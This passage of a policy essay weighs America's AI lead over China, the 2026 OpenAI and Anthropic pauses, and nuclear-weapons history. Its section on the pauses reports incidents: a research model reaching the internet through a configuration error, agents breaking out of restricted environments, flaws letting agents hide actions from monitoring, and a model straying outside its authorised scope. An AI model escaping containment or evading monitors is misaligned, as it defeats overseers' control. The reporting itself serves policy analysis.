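ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind another meets less wind. Chinese laboratories can copy methods that American ones have already proved, and by waiting a few months they can buy the same specialised training data for much less. ChinaTalk thinks these other benefits bring China's total gain from following America to somewhat more than 6.5 months.

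These spillovers still don't cancel out America's advantage in chips, and Epoch AI doubts they could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Followers also spend heavily on experiments to find out what works.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But resellers in China provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Even when the reasoning is hidden, customers can still see much of a coding agent's work, such as which files it edited and which tests it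 ran. Chinese developers have focused their distillation on this kind of work. In one campaign that Anthropic disclosed in September, Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models, targeting software engineering and other long tasks.

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic proposes would require nearly all of this copying to end. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its restrictions. The Institute for Progress equates a 16-fold compute advantage with a 13-month lead. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage would give America about 11 months, assuming China learned nothing from American models. Astral Codex Ten uses a more generous rate, equating a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would put the lead at 12.5 to 25 months. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks possible if distillation nearly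 stops, but the upper end also depends on an optimistic conversion of compute into months.

### How long a pause could last

If America stopped improving its models and China did not, Chinese developers could catch up even without new chips by finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 3.3 halvings to catch up, which would take a little over two years. A rival with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years.

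The eight-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months, and the answer changes a lot across that range. The next table shows how long the rival would need at several rates if its compute stays the same.

| Time for compute needs to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Rival has 1/2 of the leader's compute | Rival has 1/10 | Rival has 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 47 months | 56 months |
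| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months | 32 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 4.6 months | 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months | 19 months |

The last row assumes that efficiency improves sixfold each year. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then need about 15 months to catch up. Progress could be this fast if AI did more of the research. But progress could also slow during a pause, because fewer people might be looking for improvements and they might have less compute for experiments.

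China would probably keep adding chips too. If its compute doubled every year while efficiency improved at Carlsmith's rate, the combined gain would be nearly sixfold a year, and a rival starting with a tenth of the compute would need about 16 months. The Institute for Progress's figures imply faster growth, about 13-fold a year, because developers have historically bought many more chips each year as well as using them more efficiently. Export controls might prevent China from matching that pace.

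Chinese developers could also keep learning from American models already in public use. If this help remained as useful as it is today, they might catch up with released models in about seven months. Without it, they would need about 13 months at the Institute for Progress's rate, or longer if they were short of chips. A complete American halt might therefore last from seven months to a little over two years before China caught up. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because China could still study existing models and would probably have more chips each year.

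### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk analyzes two less drastic ways for America to slow down. The government could limit the inputs companies use to build models, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. Or companies could keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, and that release delays would preserve the lead or even lengthen it.

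A large cut in compute shortens the lead relatively little, because each further step in capability requires several times more compute than the one before. At the Institute for Progress's rate, a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, so each halving of American compute shortens the lead by about 3.25 months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their lead without Chinese copying would fall from 13 months to 9.75. China might still recover 6.5 months by copying, leaving a lead of 3.25 months. If copying instead recovered half of any lead, as it seems to do now, 4.9 months would remain.

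Giving up three-quarters of American compute would be riskier. The lead would fall to 6.5 months before counting what Chinese developers gain by copying, and they could erase it if copying still gained them 6.5 months. They would probably gain less, since a follower has less to learn from a leader who is only slightly ahead. Under a permanent cap on its compute, the United States would eventually lose the lead anyway if China kept adding chips.

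Limits on automated research are harder to judge. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI has become better at building its successors. If so, restricting automated research would slow America more than a modest cut in compute would. China would also have fewer new American models to copy, but Chinese laboratories that automated their own research could catch up quickly.

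Delaying releases slows the follower more directly. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and Chinese developers match it in October. The visible gap, counted from release, is seven months, and the true lead, counted from completion, is nine. Now suppose the laboratory waits until September to release the model. Chinese developers would match it the following April if they still needed seven months to copy it, but they could probably match it without copying around February. The true lead would therefore grow from nine months to 13, while the visible gap would shrink from seven months to five.

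mtslive's *America First* had made a similar argument earlier, admitting that it was speculative, and suggested measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. If the share is high, coordination among American companies could slow the frontier almost as well as a global agreement and much sooner. ChinaTalk adds that American companies would lose some revenue by waiting, but that their customers would not necessarily switch to Chinese products.

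Delaying a model's release does much less to prevent a loss of control than pausing development. The most capable model would still be running inside the laboratory, where it could escape or help build a more dangerous successor. A delay gives testers more time before criminals and rivals can use the model, but the company's researchers may spend those months working on the next one. Limiting the inputs to development requires a greater sacrifice because it slows the dangerous work itself.

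### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules that American legislators have proposed are far milder than a pause. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated what it would cost large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for the ability to cause mass casualties. He assumed testing would cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI laboratories suggested that 1% was more realistic, counting staff and delays. He allowed another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking.

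If safety rules raised costs by 2%, a tenfold American compute advantage would fall to about 9.8-fold. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, and at that rate America would lose three to six days. Selling China large numbers of advanced chips might cut the advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. On these figures, a politician who wants to protect the lead has far more reason to oppose the chip sales than the safety rules.

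In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's individual points but not his conclusion. He argues that the burden of rules goes far beyond the salaries of the people who carry them out, because everyone else has to wait for approvals and work around them. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He also expects regulations to grow and become hard to remove.

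If Krishnan is right and safety rules slow American research by 10%, they would shorten the lead by about 1.2 months each year. That is many times Alexander's estimate, but a seven-month lead would still last several years. Neither man measured the delay, which presumably varies from rule to rule. Alexander also notes that better security at data centres would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, so some safety rules could lengthen the lead.

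### Whether the time would be enough

Seven to nine months may be too short for the work Amodei has in mind. Some of that time would go to noticing a danger, agreeing that it was serious and making every leading American company stop. No company can use the whole national lead on its own, because another American company may be only weeks behind it. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to coordinate, but he says some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support.

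A country that used its whole lead for a pause would also end the pause in a close race, with more capable systems than before. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so a leader with no lead left would take no precautions. America could keep some of its lead in reserve, but a three-month reserve would leave at most six of the nine months for safety work.

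The first months of a pause could still be unusually useful, because researchers would begin with the easiest problems. Carlsmith considers the harm a delay would do even if no rival were catching up. Some people would die who might have been saved by a safe superintelligence, and humanity would be exposed for longer to other dangers such as nuclear war. He estimates that a delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. On that estimate, the main obstacle to a longer pause is that the rival could catch up, rather than that the benefits of AI would arrive later.

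Trying to gain a lead can use up more time than it provides. Carlsmith warns that if everyone races ahead, even to gain a lead they can use to slow down later, there might not be much lead to use. Suppose superintelligence is four years away, and a crash programme would bring it a year closer while lengthening America's lead from seven months to ten. America could then slow down for three months longer, but everyone would lose 12 months in which they could have worked on safety. Export controls and better security avoid this problem because they lengthen the lead without speeding up American research, although China may respond by trying harder.

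Some people would trade the lead for more time. *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025) argued that a government determined to win should at least stop giving away its advantages in chips. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis welcomed American mistakes that slow the country's AI industry, and preferred about three more years before AGI to the chance that American companies would prove more careful. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, objected that trying to win is the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation.

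The formula for the value of the whole contest shows when such a trade would be worthwhile. Suppose the lead gives America an 80% chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe is 50% whoever wins, and v is 0.5. If America gave up its lead and its chance of winning fell to 50%, the extra years would have to reduce the risk below 40% to outweigh that loss. If v were 0.8, reducing the risk below about 46.7% would be enough. Someone who expects three more years of safety research to cut the risk by more than ten percentage points should therefore accept the trade in either case.

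But giving up the lead doesn't guarantee a delay. China might use American mistakes to get ahead and finish at about the same time. In written testimony to a congressional committee, however, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build AGI. Krishnan replies to such arguments that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity.

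A long delay could also change who is ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s, since a later date would favour China in chip manufacturing and energy. America may therefore have more room to slow down alone now than it will later. A delay of several years would be safer with an agreement that also limits China.

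American officials may never feel that their lead is long enough to let them slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could do so, and none had a clear answer. She argues that they keep finding new reasons to worry, such as China's engineers or its electricity supply. Yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and abundant electricity is of limited use without advanced chips. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. That argument would also apply to a two-year lead. A government that intends to use its lead to slow down should decide beforehand how many months of the lead it will give up and what evidence of danger would make it start.

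## What developers and governments have done while ahead

A lead makes a catastrophe less likely only if whoever holds it uses it to make AI safer. Leading developers have promised for years to put safety ahead of winning. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their work, so their conduct can now be compared with their promises.

### Promises to stop

The best-known promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

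This clause applies when OpenAI is behind, but it could make the leading developer much safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the more the laggard minds losing, the fewer precautions the leader can take and still win. If the laggard would rather help than overtake, the leader can be as careful as it likes. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved its help, and it is hard to imagine it choosing a Chinese company.

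In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause in its charter as one way it had tied its incentives to a good outcome. The new principles it published in April 2026 leave the clause out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

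In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with burning a lead, which means giving up some of it to make a system safer, because only a developer that is ahead can do that. But the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if they all adopted this condition, they could all keep building a system they agreed was unsafe.

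In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. It thought a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, calls Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

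### Stopping after something went wrong

Both companies then slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

| When (2026) | Step | What it held up | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Release | Chosen in advance |
| August | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks | Training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic suspends its riskier training environments for several weeks | Training | Break-ins by AI agents |
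| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | Training | A model reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Internal tests |
| November to January | Anthropic delays its next model | Training | Chosen in advance |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Release | Chosen in advance |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepared models for release. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company said it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

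OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

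*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

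If 11 days turned up this much, a pause of several months could be very useful. But most of these repairs make it harder for an agent to get out without making it less inclined to try. Learning why a model tries to escape, and training it not to, could take much longer.

OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, less than an eighth of a seven-month American lead. The United States probably lost less time than that, because other companies kept working.

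The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was more like ordinary product testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Safety testers hope that a bad result will stop a release, and stopping one costs the company sales. But delaying a release does little to prevent a loss of control inside the laboratory.

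### Slowing down in advance

Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a leading developer slowing its training without an accident forcing it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

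Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. It is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. The security work also helps protect the American lead, so even a developer that cared only about beating China might have done some of it.

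The summer's incidents partly influenced the decision. In September, Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two things that convinced him to slow down, and had written that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. The Mythos delay came earlier, before either company had disclosed a break-in by its agents. Amodei later said that delaying had probably meant giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

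Anthropic could lose a lot of ground to an American rival in a six-week delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google overtook Anthropic during the delay, America would be no worse off against China, but the most capable system would belong to a company that had not slowed down. However, release dates don't show how fast Google was training its next models, so it may have been more careful than it looked.

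Sceptics doubt that the delay was a large sacrifice. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. In October, the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors clearly didn't panic, but the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

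The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because misleading investors in one can get a company into serious legal trouble. The delay's importance is harder to judge. Qian cites a projection by SemiAnalysis that pretraining would take only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024, while later stages of training would take 55%. Anthropic can therefore use most of its chips to improve the models it already has, although every later stage of training the next model still has to wait.

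METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company would have to pause improvements for half of every year to return to its old average pace. A six-week delay to one stage of one model is a much smaller slowdown.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares such a delay to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

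A fixed wait slows fast research proportionally more than slow research. Suppose each generation of models takes six months and work on the next can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait then adds about 8% to the time each generation takes, and a 60-day wait adds a third. If AI cut the cycle to one month, a 14-day wait would add nearly half, and a 60-day wait would triple it. The real effect today is smaller because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

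Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and the distinction is unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

### Why Anthropic doesn't stop

Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

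In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. This is a good question because only the first of Amodei's reasons involves a rival, and someone who would refuse a pause even if China joined it can't be racing only because of China.

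In the comments on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic with rough numbers. He argues that if there were an 80% chance of things going well with Anthropic building the technology quickly, and a 60% chance with another company doing so, dropping out would be a bad bet for Anthropic. He thinks a company in this position should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else.

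His argument depends on how Anthropic affects the speed of the race. If it is one of three evenly matched companies, taking part raises the average chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 66.7%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry enough to lower each company's chance by more than 6.7 percentage points, the world would be better off if Anthropic dropped out. thezvi thinks Anthropic does make others race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks it also makes other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits.

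### Letting outsiders check

In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and its pauses will be easier to believe if the evaluators can confirm them.

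According to thezvi, the access is less complete than promised because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who can't see every large computing job might not notice if a paused project resumed. This is also discouraging for a treaty with China, because if American companies hesitate to open their records to an American nonprofit, the two governments will be much more reluctant to open theirs to each other.

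### What Washington has said and signed

President Trump rejected a nationwide slowdown in AI development. Asked in September whether he would support one because of fears about safety and cybersecurity, he cited China and said, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Later that month, CBS News reported him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Whoever wins AI wins only if they keep control of what they build, which is the point in dispute.

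On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its measures may make carelessness easier to spot, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Amodei's November essay goes further, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a power to block the training of models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their capabilities. Such a law would slow Anthropic's American rivals as well as Anthropic, so the company also has a commercial reason to favour it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control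 it. He also expects the largest companies to end up writing the rules.

The government's position could change. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI development.

### Whether any lead would feel long enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, doubts that a longer lead would make American officials more willing to slow down, because nobody she asked could say how long a lead would be enough. She thinks the officials' fear comes less from the measured gap between American and Chinese models than from China's other strengths.

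She discusses six such worries, three about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about its results (commercial products, the popularity of China's open models, and how widely China's economy uses AI). She thinks many of these fears come from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

Several well-known researchers have moved back to China, but Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and can't offer as much compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Even if more researchers left America, Qian doubts that they could change who was ahead during a slowdown.

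China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China doesn't have enough advanced chips to use the rest. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker point because the government could send power to data centres first.

Chinese and American laboratories pretrain their models on largely the same, mostly Western, internet data. Fears of a Chinese data advantage rest partly on the large amount of data that China's surveillance system collects, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and China's big platforms have little incentive to share what they hold. The later stages of training need specialised data, and Qian thinks the Chinese industry that produces it is far less developed than the American one.

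These replies are convincing if the goal is to stay ahead at the frontier for another year or two, but less so if winning means selling the most AI or using it in the most factories. Someone who defines winning that way may have good reason to worry about China, but that worry is about trade and industry and is a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

Dearnaley's account of 2026 is more hopeful, and suggests that a longer lead made some caution possible. He thinks American companies have become less worried about China because they have made their models harder to distill and because AI has sped up their own research, and that this is partly why Anthropic felt able to slow down. He also notes that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic may have had less to fear from its closest American rival.

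The year's record fits both views, because nobody gave up much of the national lead. The longest delay was to a release, that of Mythos, which was held back for four months. The reasoning in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* implies that this delay probably didn't reduce America's lead over China. The known training pauses lasted only weeks. The companies have shown that they can slow down when their country loses little by it, but Qian asks whether officials would ever accept a larger loss.

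### From companies to governments

The 2026 pauses show that some slowing is possible despite competition. OpenAI stopped training its best models while Anthropic and Google were close behind, and Anthropic delayed a model while Google was releasing new ones. But these were fairly easy cases, because the delays were short, the companies could end them at any time, and nobody thought a rival was weeks away from superintelligence.

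A government would act more slowly than a company, since it may need legislation where a chief executive can just give an order. But it could make every company in the country slow down together, as the common rule does in Gan's model, so none would fall behind the others. A government that wanted to use its country's lead for safety could therefore do more with it than any company could.

Being willing to slow down is harder than being able to. A company that pauses too long loses customers, but it may win them back. A government may fear losing a war or losing power for good, and officials with that fear will accept more danger than a company would. The companies that slowed down also did so partly because of pressure from victims, journalists, investors and their own staff. A secret government project could hide an accident more easily, and its managers would have less reason to stop after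 one.

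## Weapons history, tabletop exercises and opinion surveys

Nobody has yet had to choose between losing a race to superintelligence and running a shared risk of catastrophe, but the choices people made in the nuclear age are some guide to what they would do. The Manhattan Project was a secret government race against a feared enemy, and its physicists had to consider whether their bomb could kill everyone on Earth. Role-playing exercises and opinion polls are even less direct evidence, but they concern AI itself.

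### Whether the bomb would set fire to the air

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working towards one. Many of the scientists who later joined the American project did so because they feared Germany would build the bomb first.

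In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, the fire would spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked the figures and found this extremely unlikely, because air that hot would radiate energy faster than the reactions could supply it. In a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb exploded, Teller and two colleagues made a fuller calculation and reached the same conclusion, but admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

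Oppenheimer had taken the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's research in Chicago. Compton later wrote that he would rather have accepted slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that the calculations ever produced such a figure.

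Taken literally, Compton's limit implies a very high v. Suppose the bomb would have raised the chance of an Allied victory from 80% to 90%. Someone who thought a Nazi victory half as good as an Allied one (v = 0.5) should have accepted a risk of up to about 5% of burning the atmosphere. A limit of three in a million implies a v of about 0.99997. Compton surely didn't think Nazi rule was nearly as good as freedom. He may have cared deeply about the people who would never be born, or thought that nobody had the right to gamble with humanity.

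The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is 50,000 times Compton's limit. A developer who accepts a risk close to 15% is accepting one that Compton said he would have refused even against Hitler.

The physicists had an easier problem than AI developers do. Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a question of physics, and the answer was the same for Germany and America no matter how fast they worked. Rushing could only leave them less time to check it. With AI, rushing may also increase the danger itself, and nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a superintelligence will be misaligned.

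Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test, in July 1945. Enrico Fermi offered bets that morning on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, though he was at least partly joking. A later mistake shows why a reassuring calculation doesn't guarantee safety. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. They had far more experience than anyone had in 1945, but they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium that increased the yield.

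### Carrying on after the rival had dropped out

Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full bomb programme, the same year America began building its own on an industrial scale. The Americans didn't know about Germany's decision. In late 1944, an intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German research was far behind.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed to find out whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the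 Soviet Union.

Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote this remark but mistakenly say he wrote it to Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier. They think uncertainty about Germany partly explains why the Americans put speed first. But that uncertainty was mostly gone by early 1945, and the American project continued as fast as before.

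The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat, which is discouraging for anyone who expects America or China to stop racing once its rival stops. Large projects take on new purposes, and the people working on them find reasons to finish. However, America was still at war with Japan, and its physicists no longer took the danger of igniting the atmosphere very seriously. By 1945, the government was not choosing between defeat and a shared catastrophe, so its decision to continue is weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought its own weapon might kill everyone.

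### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to do so.

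The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Only building and exploding one would show whether it worked. None of the eight members present endorsed a crash programme, and all hoped that nobody would ever develop the bomb.

They disagreed about what to promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted America to renounce the super unconditionally because they thought the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. They did not think American work would deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviets used one, they argued, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

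The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but would have made America's promise depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge. They argued that a working bomb would need tests, and that America would probably detect another country's tests even without inspectors.

The committee also advised the government to look into producing more nuclear material and to make atomic weapons suitable for the battlefield. Its members wanted America to stay strong in existing weapons without building the one they considered too dangerous. Katzke and Futerman similarly want America to lead in AI without racing to superintelligence.

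On 31 January 1950, President Truman overruled the advisers who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. The military chiefs had told him that America would be in an intolerable position if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back for moral reasons. In a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build it. The advisers present said yes, and he said that America therefore had no choice.

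America tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a device that used some fusion in August 1953, but it had a different design and about a twenty-fifth of the force. The Soviet Union didn't test a bomb that worked on the same principle as the American one until November 1955, so America was about three years ahead.

America had a three-year lead, and in hindsight the risk of waiting looks tolerable. Suppose it had accepted the Fermi–Rabi plan and begun its programme only after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. If the programme had then taken the same 33 months it actually took, America would have had a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. It would also have had well over a thousand atomic bombs throughout the wait. But Truman couldn't have known that waiting would be tolerable, and American scientists might have needed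 longer without the important design idea they had in 1951.

There is also good evidence that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet project. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on it from 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. Restraint might still have slowed the Soviet work or made an agreement easier after Stalin died in 1953, but nobody can test this.

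The advisers thought that losing this race would do America little harm, because atomic bombs could already destroy any Soviet city. Their case therefore did not depend on trusting Stalin. The same argument would apply to superintelligence as long as nuclear weapons could still deter a country that had it, as Fearon thinks they could.

### A bomb does not act against its owner

A hydrogen bomb stays where its owner puts it and explodes only if someone sets it off or there is an accident. The greatest danger in building one was that the other side would build one too and the two countries would go to war. Each government could avoid that war by deciding not to fight, and for more than seventy years none has used a hydrogen bomb in war. A misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without any decision by its owner, and the owner's enemies could not prevent it by threatening or bargaining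 with a government. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence about whether officials will race than about whether a race to superintelligence would end safely.

Biological weapons are closer to AI in this respect, because a disease can spread to the country that made it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a theory that countries have rarely used such weapons partly because they might infect their own side.

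Soviet leaders built biological weapons even though the weapons endangered them too. President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like the scientists of the Manhattan Project, put speed ahead of safety partly because they feared their rival would catch up. America had in fact stopped, but without inspections the Soviet Union had no proof of this.

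### "Better dead than red"

Once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, people in the West began to argue about whether to risk annihilation to avoid communist rule. "Better dead than red" became a slogan for those who would take the risk, and "better red than dead" for those who would not.

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated nuclear disarmament in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine, in 1958. Russell wanted both sides to disarm. If the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement, he would rather the West give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally, even if communists then ruled the world, than fight a war that might exterminate humanity. He detested communism but thought a tyranny could soften in time, while extinction would be permanent.

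Hook replied that survival was not the highest good, and that people who would give up anything for it would lose what made life worth living. He also argued, more practically, that if the West was clearly willing to fight, it would probably not have to fight or surrender. He thought that if its enemies knew it preferred surrender, they would keep making demands.

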